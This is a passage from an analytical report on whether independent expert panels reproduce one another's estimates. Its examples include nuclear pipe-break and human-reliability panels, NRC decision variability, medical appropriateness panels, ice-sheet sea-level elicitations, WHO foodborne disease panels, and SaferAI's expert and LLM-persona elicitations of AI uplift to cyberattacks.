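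Galyean and Bengt Lydell worked from records of past cracks and leaks. David Harris and Vic Chapman used probabilistic fracture mechanics, in which a computer model simulates how cracks start and grow. (Chapman analyzed only the three pipes in pressurized water reactors.)

For small breaks, Galyean's and Lydell's estimates were within a factor of ten of each other on all five pipes. They used different databases, but Lydell's contained everything in Galyean's, and both applied similar rules for how often a damaged pipe goes on to rupture. With largely the same evidence and similar methods, they would be expected to agree about this closely.

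Harris and Chapman also agreed within a factor of ten on one pipe, the surge line, but their estimates for a nozzle that feeds make-up water into the circuit differed by seven orders of magnitude. A metal sleeve protects this nozzle from sudden changes of temperature. Harris assumed that the sleeve had failed, as it typically had where inspectors found cracks, and Chapman assumed that it was intact. When Harris repeated the calculation with an intact sleeve, the gap shrank to three orders of magnitude, so this assumption accounted for a factor of about 10,000. The NRC could attribute the remaining factor of 1,000 only to unexplained differences between the models.

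Chapman's figure for the hot leg, the large pipe that carries heated water out of the reactor, was below 1 in 10 billion per year. The specification listed stress corrosion as a cause of damage, but Chapman modeled only the growth of existing flaws through fatigue. Harris included both and got a much higher frequency. The two analysts had in effect estimated different quantities, and Chapman's figure may well have been right for fatigue alone.

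The analysts also revised their own figures. Lydell's and Harris's interim estimates were generally within a factor of two of their final ones, but a few changed by a factor of ten or more. Some of Galyean's and Chapman's changed by a factor of about ten. Stopping the work a few months earlier could therefore have changed some inputs tenfold, although these revisions don't measure repeatability because the analysts were still improving their calculations.

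All twelve panelists saw the results, and each chose a reference case as a starting point. Many chose cases based on operating records. This probably made the panel's answers more alike, because the panelists would have anchored on the same few figures. If four other analysts had prepared the reference cases, the whole panel's answers might have shifted up or down together, and that shift would be part of the panel-level term τ.

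### The weight of one high estimate

The panel's results depended more on how the NRC combined the answers than on any other choice it tested. The agency calculated a break frequency for each panelist and used the geometric mean of these as its main result. It also tried averaging the panelists' probability distributions, which gives the arithmetic mean of their mean estimates. The table shows how many times higher the mean frequency was with the second method.

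| Leak rate exceeds (gallons a minute) | Boiling water | Pressurized water |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,500 | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| 5,000 | 14 | 5.2 |
| 25,000 | 42 | 6.3 |
| 100,000 | 4.5 | 11 |
| 500,000 | 8.6 | 26 |

The medians were much steadier, and in most categories the two methods gave medians within a factor of two of each other.

One panelist caused the 42-fold difference between the arithmetic and geometric means. For leaks above 25,000 gallons a minute in boiling water reactors, the geometric mean was about 6 per million years and the arithmetic mean was 260. If nine people answered, that panelist's estimate must have been nearly 400 times the geometric mean. If the NRC had recruited someone with a typical view instead, the geometric mean would have fallen by a factor of about two and the arithmetic mean by a factor of well over ten.

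The NRC did not recommend one set of estimates for every purpose. Its staff considered the results of all the methods when they chose a break size for the proposed rule. This was reasonable, but a PRA needs a single distribution for each input, so an analyst who takes one from the report has to choose which set of estimates to use.

### Checking the panel against events

Enough small breaks have happened to compare the estimates with experience. The NRC counted those that had occurred at US plants by December 2006. The last two columns of the table are in breaks per million calendar years at one plant.

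| Type of break | Events | Rate from events | Panel's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling water reactors, all | 0 in 1,023 reactor-years | 550 | 650 |
| Pressurized water, steam generator tubes | 8 in 1,986 reactor-years | 3,200 | 3,700 |
| Pressurized water, everything else | 1 in 1,986 reactor-years | 400 | 1,900 |

The agreement on steam generator tubes shows little about the panelists' judgment, because the organizers had given them a figure of 3,500, derived from the same events, as a reference case. The panelists saw no reason to change it much, and another panel with the same reference case would probably have agreed too.

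No breaks had occurred in boiling water reactors, so the rate estimated from events depends on a statistical convention. The NRC used the rate that would give a 50% chance of no breaks. A rate of about 2,300 would still have given a 5% chance of no breaks, so the panel's estimate could have been more than three times higher without contradicting the record.

The fivefold difference in the last row is the most informative. The panelists deliberately set their estimate above the historical rate because they thought stress corrosion had made breaks more likely. The historical rate is based on only one event, and its 95% upper limit is 1,900, the same as the panel's estimate. Another break, at the Catawba plant in 1986, leaked about 80 gallons a minute, just under the threshold of 100. Counting it would double the observed rate. The record therefore cannot show whether the panelists were right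 to raise the estimate.

### A probability that later became negligible

Some estimates concern a physical process that nobody has observed in a real reactor. If a core melts and falls into water at the bottom of the vessel, the water might flash to steam violently enough to throw the top of the vessel through the containment building. This would release radioactive material early in the accident, so its probability strongly influenced the risk to the public.

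Separate studies differed by orders of magnitude in their estimates of the probability that a steam explosion during a core melt would breach the containment. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) gave a median probability of 1 in 100 per core melt, with a range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000. NRC staff who studied the Zion and Indian Point plants later concluded that the probability was at least a hundred times lower. Another study obtained 1 in 10,000 from the middle of its range of assumptions and a probability of 1 from the upper end, but cautioned against treating the middle figure as a best estimate.

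These groups used different methods and worked at different times, so the hundredfold gap does not measure the effect of choosing different experts. But the third study explains why a gap this large was possible. When plausible assumptions allow any probability up to certainty, the central estimate depends mostly on which assumptions the analysts consider typical, and two competent groups can easily disagree about that.

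The NRC's NUREG-1150 study still treated these explosions as a possible cause of containment failure. After reviewers criticized the 1987 draft, the NRC substantially changed the underlying technical analyses for the second draft in 1989, so any shift in the estimates would reflect much more than a change of experts. Brunett, Denning and Aldemir (2014), in *A Reassessment of Low Probability Containment Failure Modes and Phenomena*, reviewed the later research and concluded that analysts could exclude such explosions inside the vessel from further consideration.

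### Several teams with one method

Human reliability analysis estimates the probability that operators fail to take a required action, such as opening a valve in time. Because analysts have written step-by-step methods for it, organizers can have several teams apply the same method to the same operator actions. This comes closer to isolating the analyst's effect on the estimate than any of the comparisons above.

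Early benchmarks tested reproducibility only in part. *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988) describes one that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre organized to assess the state of the art. Its fifteen teams came from industry, utilities and licensing bodies in eleven countries. A later European exercise on severe accidents, reported in *Benchmark exercise on expert judgment techniques in PSA Level 2* (Cojazzi, Fogli et al., 2001), also concentrated on methods. It applied five structured elicitation methods to one problem, so it tested robustness rather than reproducibility.

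The International Empirical Study judged predictions against what real crews did in a simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Earlier benchmarks had mostly compared methods with each other, as Boring, Forester and colleagues explain in *Lessons learned on benchmarking from the international human reliability analysis empirical study*. The NRC notes that the organizers defined the operator actions in advance. This removed one source of disagreement, because teams that choose which actions to analyze may leave out different ones.

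A later US study assigned some methods to more than one of its nine teams. Two teams used ATHEANA, two used SPAR-H, two used ASEP and two used a method from EPRI. Each pair applied the same method to the same actions, so only the team differed.

Teams that follow the same method correctly can still reach different estimates, because they must work out how the action could go wrong, rate conditions such as stress and time pressure, and judge whether one person's mistake makes the next person's more likely. Suppose a method starts from 1 failure in 1,000 attempts and multiplies by 2 for high stress, 5 for extreme stress and 5 for unclear instructions. A team that rates the stress as high and the instructions as clear gets 2 in 1,000. A team that rates the stress as extreme and the instructions as unclear gets 25 in 1,000, which is 12.5 times the first estimate.

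The judgment about whether mistakes are linked can matter even more. If an operator has a 1 in 100 chance of missing an alarm, and a supervisor has the same chance of failing to notice the omission, both fail once in 10,000 times if their mistakes are independent. If the supervisor trusts the operator without checking, both fail once in 100 times. Teams can disagree about this because they picture the control room differently, much as Harris and Chapman did with the nozzle.

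Four pairs of teams are also too few to measure the effect precisely. If the spread between teams is similar under each method, four pairs that assess one action give about as much information as five panels that answer one question. The true spread could therefore be nearly three times the estimate. Assessing more actions helps only partly, because a team's habits affect all its answers.

The simulator can show which actions crews find difficult, but not whether a very small probability is right. If none of ten crews fails, the true probability of failure could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. That result would be compatible with both one team's prediction of 1 in 100 and another's of 1 in 10,000.

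### The same case before different officials

Officials who receive the same number from a PRA may act on it differently. Barhorst-Cates, Hanna and Ciavarelli (2026) tested this at the NRC in *An Evaluation of Decision Variability in Two Nuclear Power Regulatory Processes*. They call their test a noise audit, where "noise" means unwanted variation between judgments that ought to be the same.

They wrote five scenarios for each of two decisions: what kind of inspection to send after an incident, from a routine check to a full investigation team, and how serious a safety finding was, on a scale of green, white, yellow and red. Each scenario included a low, medium or high calculated risk, presented in the format that officials normally see. In some scenarios the other evidence agreed with the calculation, and in others it was less clear.

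Ten officials took part in the inspection survey, and the same ten plus three more took part in the other. They averaged about fourteen years of experience with these decisions, and each answered alone.

| Scenario | Choice of inspection | Seriousness of finding |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, clear | All chose the same | 58% green, 42% white |
| Low risk, less clear | All chose the same | 50% green, 50% white |
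| Medium risk | 56% routine, 44% special | 59% green, 33% white, 8% yellow |
| High risk, clear | 78% augmented, 22% special | White to red |
| High risk, less clear | 11% augmented, 89% special | White or yellow |

The officials were fairly consistent about inspections. They split almost evenly only in the medium-risk scenario, which the researchers had designed to fall on the border between two responses. An NRC specialist judged 96% of the choices proportionate to the risk.

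The officials were much less consistent about seriousness, even where the risk was low and the evidence clear. In either low-risk scenario, two officials picked at random would have agreed only about half the time. The specialist judged 64% of the choices proportionate, 21% too severe and 16% too lenient. None of this variation came from the PRA, because all the officials had the same calculated risk. Even if two panels agreed perfectly on the PRA's inputs, the regulator's response would still depend partly on who read the result.

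The difference between the two decisions has several possible explanations. The color scale has narrower bands, so it requires a more precise judgment. Officials also said they would normally ask the plant's operator for more information and request further analysis, which a written survey did not allow. Barhorst-Cates and colleagues accept that their scenarios may have conveyed a higher or lower risk than they intended, and they ran no statistical tests because the samples were small. A single specialist judged what was proportionate.

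The survey also measured variation between individuals, but in practice four voting members decide together how serious a finding is. Voting would not necessarily remove the variation. If officials in general are evenly split between green and white, a panel of four will tie 38% of the time, and two independent panels will reach the same clear majority only about 20% of the time. Discussion can break a tie, but the experiments on grant review give little reason to expect two panels to break it the same way. Barhorst-Cates and colleagues recommend that officials form their own judgments before the meeting, which would at least leave a record of how divided they were.

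## Experiments with parallel panels on one protocol

Most of the earthquake and nuclear comparisons changed the method or the evidence along with the experts. A few experiments in medicine and climate science come closer to varying only the experts, because the organizers put the same questions to separate panels at about the same time.

### Randomly drawn panels of doctors

Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) probably ran the strictest of these tests, in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse of Medical Procedures*. They studied the appropriateness method, which RAND and the University of California at Los Angeles developed to find out whether doctors perform a procedure too often or too rarely. A panel rates a long list of clinical scenarios, each describing a type of patient, from 1 to 9 according to the procedure's balance of risk and benefit. The final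 ratings classify whether the procedure is inappropriate in each scenario, which identifies overuse, and whether it is necessary, which identifies underuse.

The researchers chose coronary revascularization, which restores blood flow to the heart, and hysterectomy, the removal of the womb. Specialty societies nominated experts for each procedure, and the researchers drew three panels of nine from the list by stratified random sampling. Because the draw was random, differences between panels could come only from chance or from what happened inside each panel, not from the organizers' contacts.

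| Judgment | Agreement between each pair of panels | Three-way kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Revascularization is inappropriate | 95%, 94%, 96% | 0.52 |
| Revascularization is necessary | 93%, 92%, 92% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy is inappropriate | 88%, 70%, 74% | 0.51 |

The top two rows have almost the same agreement but very different kappas, because kappa corrects for chance and the categories differ in size. If the three panels used each category at similar rates, the figures imply that they called revascularization inappropriate in only about 6% of scenarios. Panels assigning that label at random at that rate would agree on about 90% of scenarios, so 95% is only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. For "necessary", random labels would agree about 55% of the time, and the panels agreed far more often than that.

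One of the three hysterectomy panels caused most of the disagreement among them. When three panels sort a scenario into two categories and don't all agree, one of them must be alone, so the pairwise rates show how often each panel was the odd one out. For inappropriate revascularization, the three panels were alone on roughly 1.5%, 2.5% and 3.5% of scenarios. For hysterectomy, the figures were 4%, 8% and 22%. The panel with the highest figure may have happened to include several unusually strict or lenient doctors, or its discussions may have gone differently, and three panels are too few to tell which.

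### How 95% agreement can leave a twofold gap

Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's criteria to real patients who had undergone the procedures. The proportion classified as necessary varied by 20% between panels, while the proportion classified as inappropriate varied by 100%, so measured overuse was twice as high under one panel's criteria as under another's.

Suppose one panel's criteria label 40 of 1,000 operations inappropriate and another's label 80, with 35 in common. The panels agree on 950 operations, and kappa is 0.56, close to the published figure for revascularization. But because the inappropriate category is rare, the 50 disagreements make up more than half of the 85 operations that either panel put in that category.

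The average also doesn't show which scenarios panels disagree on. Suppose a panel of nine calls a scenario inappropriate if at least five members do. If 90% of qualified doctors hold that view, practically every panel will reach the same verdict. If 70% hold it, about one panel in ten will go the other way, and if the profession is evenly split, either verdict is equally likely. Overall agreement of 95% could therefore mean that two panels always agree on nine easy scenarios out of ten, but only half the time on the tenth, which is the only one that needs a panel.

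Shekelle and colleagues concluded that the criteria may be useful for comparing populations but should not by themselves direct the care of individual patients. This seems right, because a panel that is twice as strict as another will roughly double the apparent overuse at every hospital but leave the ranking of hospitals much the same. LLNL and EPRI similarly disagreed about the hazard but ranked the reactor sites in much the same order. For an individual patient near the threshold, however, the choice of panel can change whether the procedure is judged appropriate.

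### Specialists, generalists and panels that never met

*Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* (1999) applied a similar test to eye surgery, but its panels differed by design. One had only ophthalmologists. The other two mixed specialties, and one of them met while the other worked by mail. All three scored 2,894 scenarios, and the researchers matched 1,020 real operations to those scenarios.

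| Panel | Operations appropriate | Operations uncertain | Operations inappropriate | Scenarios inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 92% | 8% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Mixed, convened | 92% | 7% | 1.9% | 6.6% |
| Mixed, by mail | 70% | 26% | 3.5% | 7.3% |

The weighted three-way kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.53, almost the same as for overuse in Shekelle's study. The two mixed panels rejected about the same share of scenarios, and both rejected more than fifteen times as many as the ophthalmologists did. This may be because people who perform an operation for a living view it more favorably, or because they know more about it. Working by mail seems to have left far more operations in the uncertain category. With only one panel of each kind, though, either difference could be partly due to chance.

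The researchers warned that the matching 92% in the top two rows may reflect how little overuse there was to find rather than high reproducibility. The 1,020 operations fell into just 259 of the scenarios. Since most of the list never came up, agreement over the full list is a poor measure of agreement about patients. The estimates of overuse range from about one operation to about 36, even though every panel would say that overuse is rare.

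### Four panels online

*Conducting Online Expert panels* (2011) tested whether parallel panels could work over the internet. The study team recruited 119 specialists to decide what defines "continuous quality improvement", a loosely used term in health care. The team randomly assigned the specialists to two small panels, of 19 and 21, and two large ones, of 39 and 40, balancing researchers and practitioners. In the first week, participants rated eleven possible features of the definition. In the second, they saw their own panel's medians and quartiles and discussed them anonymously, and in the third they rated the features again. A feature counted as important if more than two-thirds of a panel rated it above 3 on a five-point scale.

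At the end, all four panels agreed about five of the eleven features, and the four-way kappa was 0.36. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept anything above 0.2, which is a low bar for a number that feeds a risk model. Kappa was 0.38 between the large panels and 0.24 between the small ones, which might suggest that bigger panels reproduce better. But the published totals imply that the large panels agreed on eight features and the small ones on seven, so the whole difference rests on one feature. One large and one small panel agreed on all eleven, while the other large and small panels agreed on only six, for a kappa of about 0.07. (The paper gives one panel's count of important features as seven, but only eight fits its other figures.)

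The panels also shrank. According to *Conducting Online Expert panels*, ten people finished in each small panel, and 32 and 27 in the large ones. A larger panel would help with some features, but not with those whose support among all specialists is close to the two-thirds threshold. If 80% of all specialists consider a feature important, a panel of ten will reach the threshold 88% of the time and a panel of 32 will reach it 96% of the time. If 70% do, both will reach it about 65% of the time.

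Discussion may have pushed the panels apart. Disagreement within panels fell in 36 of 43 comparisons between the first and last ratings, but disagreement between panels grew. All four panels agreed about seven features before the discussion and only five after it, and kappa, calculated the same way both times, fell from about 0.58 to 0.36. This matches the grant-review experiments. The evidence is modest, since there were only eleven features and 12 of the 91 participants who started dropped out. A definition, like a grant score, is also partly a convention.

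### Two panels on the ice sheets

The best example with continuous quantities comes from climate science. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea level rise from structured expert judgement*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) used one protocol with 13 experts in Washington in January 2018 and nine others near London the following month. The experts estimated how much the ice sheets of Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica would add to sea level if the world warmed by 2°C or 5°C. For each ice sheet, they gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for snow accumulation, meltwater runoff and ice discharge into the sea. They also judged how strongly these processes would vary together, which affects the total considerably.

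The table gives the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the total, in centimeters of sea-level rise relative to what the 2000–2010 rate would produce. A negative figure means a smaller contribution than at that rate.

| Year and warming | Washington panel | London panel |
|---|---|---|
| 2100, 5°C | 0, 48, 157 | −5, 42, 198 |
| 2100, 2°C | −5, 21, 75 | −10, 11, 60 |
| 2200, 5°C | −12, 118, 505 | −16, 142, 610 |
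| 2200, 2°C | −12, 64, 220 | −16, 58, 237 |
| 2300, 5°C | −15, 211, 750 | −10, 245, 982 |
| 2300, 2°C | −32, 109, 394 | −18, 107, 450 |

Bamber and colleagues rightly describe this as good general agreement. The medians are within about 20% of each other in five of the six rows. The exception is 2100 with 2°C of warming, where they differ almost twofold, though only by 10 centimeters. The 95th percentiles are all within about a third of each other, so the upper tails agreed about as well as the medians in proportion. But the upper tails differed more in centimeters, which someone designing a sea wall has to work in. For 2100 with 5°C of warming, the medians are 6 centimeters apart and the 95th percentiles are 41 centimeters apart.

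Either panel's estimates would probably have supported the same planning threshold. Bamber and colleagues support planning for scenarios with more than 2 meters of sea-level rise this century. With the 2000–2010 rate added back, the London panel's 95th percentile for the ice sheets' contribution alone exceeds 2 meters at 5°C of warming. The Washington panel's falls about 35 centimeters short, but expanding seawater and melting glaciers could well make up the difference.

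### Agreement in total, disagreement in parts

The totals agree partly because differences between the panels cancel. The next table gives the 5°C medians and 95th percentiles for each ice sheet.

| Ice sheet | 2100, Washington | 2100, London | 2200, Washington | 2200, London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland | 18, 100 | 15, 53 | 46, 216 | 44, 167 |
| West Antarctica | 18, 68 | 23, 106 | 48, 191 | 82, 321 |
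| East Antarctica | 3, 21 | 2, 44 | 6, 45 | 3, 134 |

The Washington panel saw more danger in Greenland than the London panel did, and less in Antarctica. For East Antarctica in 2200, Washington's 95th percentile was 45 centimeters and London's was 134, although Washington's median was higher.

A gap like that can arise even when the panels' estimates of the danger differ by much less than a factor of three. Their means for East Antarctica in 2200 are 28 and 43 centimeters, which differ by a factor of only 1.5. Both means are far above the medians, so they come mostly from a small chance of a very large loss. Suppose one panel gives a 4% chance to a collapse that adds 130 centimeters, the other gives it 6%, and both otherwise expect almost nothing. The 95th percentile is then close to zero for the first panel and 130 centimeters for the second, because 5% falls between their probabilities.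 When a small difference in probability can change a percentile this much, it would be safer to compare the panels' probabilities of collapse directly.

The medians for 2200 match almost exactly for Greenland but differ by a factor of 1.7 for West Antarctica, possibly because the experts disagreed more about what is causing change there. Asked whether recent changes came mainly from natural variability or from external causes such as warming, they split their votes 2.8 to 19.2 for Greenland and 11.2 to 10.8 for West Antarctica. Two panels drawn from an evenly split field can easily end up with different balances of opinion.

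### Panels of two

These results depend on far fewer than 22 people. Bamber and colleagues weighted experts by performance, and the rows above use the accuracy cutoff that gives the combined result its best score. Only two of the London experts had an accuracy score above 0.01, and the published scores would give those two about 98% of the weight at any cutoff. When the researchers optimized the weights over both panels together, only two people kept any weight, both apparently from Washington. The Washington rows probably depend on the same two. The comparison is then closer to one pair of experts against another, and agreement within a third may be partly due to luck or to top scorers thinking alike.

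The published table gives results under other weights for the Washington panel but not for London. For 2200 with 5°C of warming, Washington's 95th percentile is 505 centimeters with optimized weights, 769 when all six sufficiently accurate experts are weighted by their scores, and 904 when those six are weighted equally. The corresponding medians are 118, 112 and 125. Changing the weights therefore changed the 95th percentile by a factor of up to 1.8, compared with 1.2 for changing the panel, so in this case the estimate was more reproducible across panels than robust to the choice of weights.

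The researchers also excluded one expert from each panel. The London expert had interpreted the three ice processes differently from the questionnaire, and the Washington expert had misread the baseline values. These exclusions are defensible, but they make the panels look more alike than two panels would if nobody had checked for misreadings. If one expert in eleven misreads the questions, some organizers will fail to notice.

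The London workshop exposed another misunderstanding, which the Washington panel had not revealed. Some of the ice that flows into the sea only displaces water that was already there, so it does not raise the sea level. Only four of the 22 experts had included this ice in their discharge estimates. One of the four was heavily weighted, so the researchers corrected that expert's Antarctic figures with ratios from an ice-sheet model. Without a second panel, the error might well have stayed in the results. Measures of agreement do not capture this benefit of replication.

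Both panels received the same briefing, and Bamber and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller test would also vary the recruitment and the elicitation team. They describe one such test, which the authorities in Brussels required before the European Union adopted Cooke's method for its models of the consequences of nuclear accidents. Different teams ran parallel elicitations with the same protocol and independently recruited different experts, so the comparison reflected the facilitators' influence as well as the experts'. Bamber and colleagues report strong convergence between the two groups but give no figures. They also cite more than seventy elicitations over 14 years about the volcano on Montserrat, which were consistent, though many of the same experts took part repeatedly and the volcano kept changing.

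### The World Health Organization's hundreds of panels

The World Health Organization (WHO) has run by far the largest elicitations in health. In 2013 and 2014, 72 experts on 134 panels estimated what share of various diseases people catch from food rather than from water, animals or other sources. These panels cannot count as independent experiments, as Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues (2016) explain in *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*. Only 112 had distinct memberships, and many of those differed by a few people. The performance weights often selected the same experts on several panels, which made the weighting identical. The panels also assessed different hazards and regions, so they would not have been replicates even with separate memberships.

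WHO repeated the exercise on a larger scale for its 2026 estimates. *Structured Expert Judgment Findings Informing World Health Organization Foodborne Disease Estimates 2026* (Nane, Hald and colleagues, 2026) covers 160 experts, 505 distinct panels and 40 hazards, 19 of which had earlier estimates from the same method. For those 19, the organizers showed the new experts the earlier results, recalculated for new regional boundaries, and asked what might have changed since. As at Yucca Mountain, the new estimates are therefore not independent of the old ones, and comparing them is a weaker test of reproducibility than it would have been if the experts had answered blind.

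The 2026 study is more useful on panel size. Despite a worldwide search, 150 of the 505 panels had only four members. Nane and colleagues scored each panel's combined answers for statistical accuracy on test questions, where higher is better. With optimized weights, the average score was 0.27 for panels of four and 0.72 for panels of 22, and the correlation between size and score was 0.82. With equal weights, the average scores were 0.39 and 0.54, and the correlation was only 0.21. Small panels that use optimized weights seem to depend more on whom the organizers could recruit. As in de Nooy's comparison, accuracy scores are only indirect evidence about reproducibility.

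Where few experts were available, the organizers merged the answers from similar regions and used the same result for each. Only 213 of the 632 combinations of hazard and region had enough experts of their own. Identical figures for two neighboring regions may therefore come from a single merged panel.

Some of the headline findings depend on a threshold. *World Health Organization attribution of burden of foodborne diseases to transmission pathways and foods* (Pires, Mughini-Gras and colleagues, 2026) classifies 13 of 29 hazards as mainly foodborne, meaning that food accounts for more than half of the burden. *WHO estimates of the global, regional, and national burden* (Majowicz, Colston and colleagues, 2026) gives worldwide foodborne shares for 14 diarrheal hazards, and for five of them the uncertainty range includes 50%. The share for *Campylobacter*, a common cause of food poisoning,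 is 51%, with a range of 41% to 61%. These ranges do not measure how far panels would differ, but an estimate from a second panel that was only two percentage points lower would reverse the *Campylobacter* classification, and few people would call so small a difference a disagreement.

### From medians to rare events

The quantities in these experiments limit how far panels can diverge. Doctors rated scenarios on a nine-point scale, the share of a disease that comes from food cannot exceed 100%, and glaciologists started from measured rates of ice loss. Nothing comparable constrains estimates of the yearly probability of a catastrophe, so two panels can place it at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 without either answer looking absurd. The twofold agreement on ice-sheet medians is therefore closer to a best case for rare-event panels than to a typical result.

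The ice-sheet panels can also show how agreement weakens as events become rarer. If the upper half of each panel's distribution for 2100 with 5°C of warming is lognormal, with the published median and 95th percentile, the distributions imply the following probabilities of exceeding a given contribution.

| Contribution exceeds | Washington | London | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 meters | 2.4% | 4.9% | 2 |
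| 3 meters | 0.55% | 1.9% | 3.4 |
| 5 meters | 0.06% | 0.43% | 7.5 |

Neither panel gave figures beyond the 95th percentile, and ice may have physical limits that a lognormal curve does not reflect, so the lower rows only illustrate the arithmetic. Still, panels whose medians are 14% apart can imply probabilities that differ severalfold for an event that both consider very unlikely, and risk models usually need the probabilities of such events. Asking experts for the probability directly avoids the extrapolation, but they must then judge the far tail with little evidence, and the pipe-break panel's estimates varied most there.

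Relative judgments should agree better across panels than absolute estimates. A panel that is strict about everything will inflate every estimate, but the ratio between two options can stay about the same. The medical results support using panels for such comparisons, although the ice-sheet panels show that two groups can also disagree about which part of a system is the most dangerous.

For a decision with a fixed limit, the distance between the limit and the field's typical estimate matters most. In the earlier example of nine experts per panel, with σ = 1 and no panel-level term, two panels will reach opposite verdicts half the time if the typical estimate is exactly at the limit. They will do so 30% of the time if the typical estimate is half the limit, and about 0.3% of the time if it is a tenth of the limit.

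## What existing AI risk elicitations show about reproducibility

No study published by December 2026 appears to have asked a second, independently recruited panel to estimate the inputs of an existing AI risk model. Researchers have elicited many such inputs, mostly about cyberattacks and human-caused epidemics. Several studies compare groups: two halves of a workshop, people and simulated experts, specialists and generalist forecasters, or an author and the author's reviewers. The workshop comes closest to testing reproducibility, but only five people gave usable answers to all its questions.

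### Two groups in one workshop

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, builds quantitative models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot for this work, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They asked cybersecurity experts to estimate a single input, the chance that a criminal group succeeds in creating malware with help from a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. They told the experts that the chance was 25% without an LLM. They described the LLM's ability by naming the hardest task it could solve out of five from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises.

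Nine experts attended, and the organizers split them into two groups to keep the discussions manageable. They separated colleagues and included people from both the public and private sectors in each group. Both groups received the same material, followed the IDEA protocol, and had 15 minutes per task. Two people left after an hour, and the organizers dropped two others who had misread the question. That left three experts in Group A and two in Group B for the last three tasks. The table gives averages calculated from their published final answers.

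| Hardest task the LLM can solve (fastest human team's time) | Group A | Group B | A's increase over 25% | B's increase over 25% | Ratio of increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 3 points | 2 points | 1.6 |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 17 points | 3 points | 6.2 |
| 2 hours | 39% | 30% | 14 points | 5 points | 2.8 |
| 4 hours | 58% | 33% | 33 points | 8 points | 4.2 |
| 5.5 hours | 72% | 38% | 47 points | 13 points | 3.6 |

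On the hardest task, the two probabilities differ by a factor of 1.9, but the increases (uplift) differ by a factor of 3.6. Uplift matters more for a safeguard model.

Agreement within each group did not indicate how far apart the groups were. The final answers on the hardest task were 70%, 70% and 75% in Group A, and 38% and 38% in Group B. An analyst who treated these as independent answers would have put the 95% limit on the gap between the groups at about 7 percentage points, but the actual gap was 34.

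Each group had settled on its own view of what the exercises meant. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so an LLM that could solve hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that solving the exercises showed little, because they were isolated puzzles and real malware development involves many connected problems. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to consider how realistic a task was rather than how hard it was. Discussion seems to have spread a convention within each group, as it may have done on the grant-review panels.

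Chance could also have produced the gap. If two of the five remaining experts were skeptics from the start, a random split had a one in ten chance of putting both in the group of two. The private answers on the 42-minute task are slightly stronger evidence of a real difference. All three people in Group B gave lower answers than all four in Group A, which a random split would produce one time in 35. But the groups had already discussed an earlier task by then.

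Murray and colleagues concluded that more exercises of the same kind would not resolve the disagreement, because the experts disagreed about whether such exercises are informative. They recommend measuring the steps of an attack more directly, for example in trials that compare people with and without an LLM. They also published a combined estimate of 40 to 65% for an LLM that can solve the whole benchmark, but neither group's average for the hardest task falls inside that range.

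### One human panel for nine models

SaferAI's larger study also used only one human panel. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Human experts estimated AI's effect for one of the nine, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies.

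The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine accepted. Each expert had to give 50 best guesses, one for each of ten inputs at five levels of AI capability, with ranges and reasons, and then repeat the exercise after a discussion. Recruiting another nine might be difficult, since the field is small. At least three participants in the pilot later co-wrote the larger study.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew with the AI's capability, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

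*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), whose second author also co-wrote the ransomware study, reports some of the panel's figures. The experts started from a baseline of 10 attackers without AI. Their estimates for the most capable AI had an average of 52 in the first round and a median of 30 in the second. Some experts may have lowered their estimates between rounds, but an average so far above the median usually means that a few estimates were very high. For attempts per attacker, which started at 200, the corresponding figures were 524 and 400.

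A few high answers matter because of how the model combines them. It picks an expert at random, draws all the inputs from that person's distributions, multiplies them, and repeats this many times. If one expert gives high estimates for every input, the method keeps those estimates together, which is realistic, but it also lets that expert dominate the mean. The mean increase in total risk was above the 75th percentile of the distribution, so it depended heavily on the highest quarter of the draws. LLNL's first earthquake study had the same problem. A second panel without an expert who gave such high estimates could have produced a much lower mean.

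The experts' ranges would not have reliably corrected for this, because experts whose answers were far from the group average did not consistently give wider ranges. The correlation between an expert's distance from the average and the width of their range was only 0.38 on average, and it varied from 0.08 to 0.8. Some answers also appeared to be mistakes. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI starting point, perhaps because they had overlooked it.

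### Simulated experts

For the other eight types of attack, SaferAI used an LLM in place of human experts. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues explain that too few people know both AI and the particular risk. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and asked each for estimates. They tested the method on the ransomware model, where they could compare the LLM's estimates with those of the nine people.

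The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The resulting estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times smaller than the human panel's. For example, if the estimates of attackers, attempts and damage are each 54% lower, their product is about ten times smaller.

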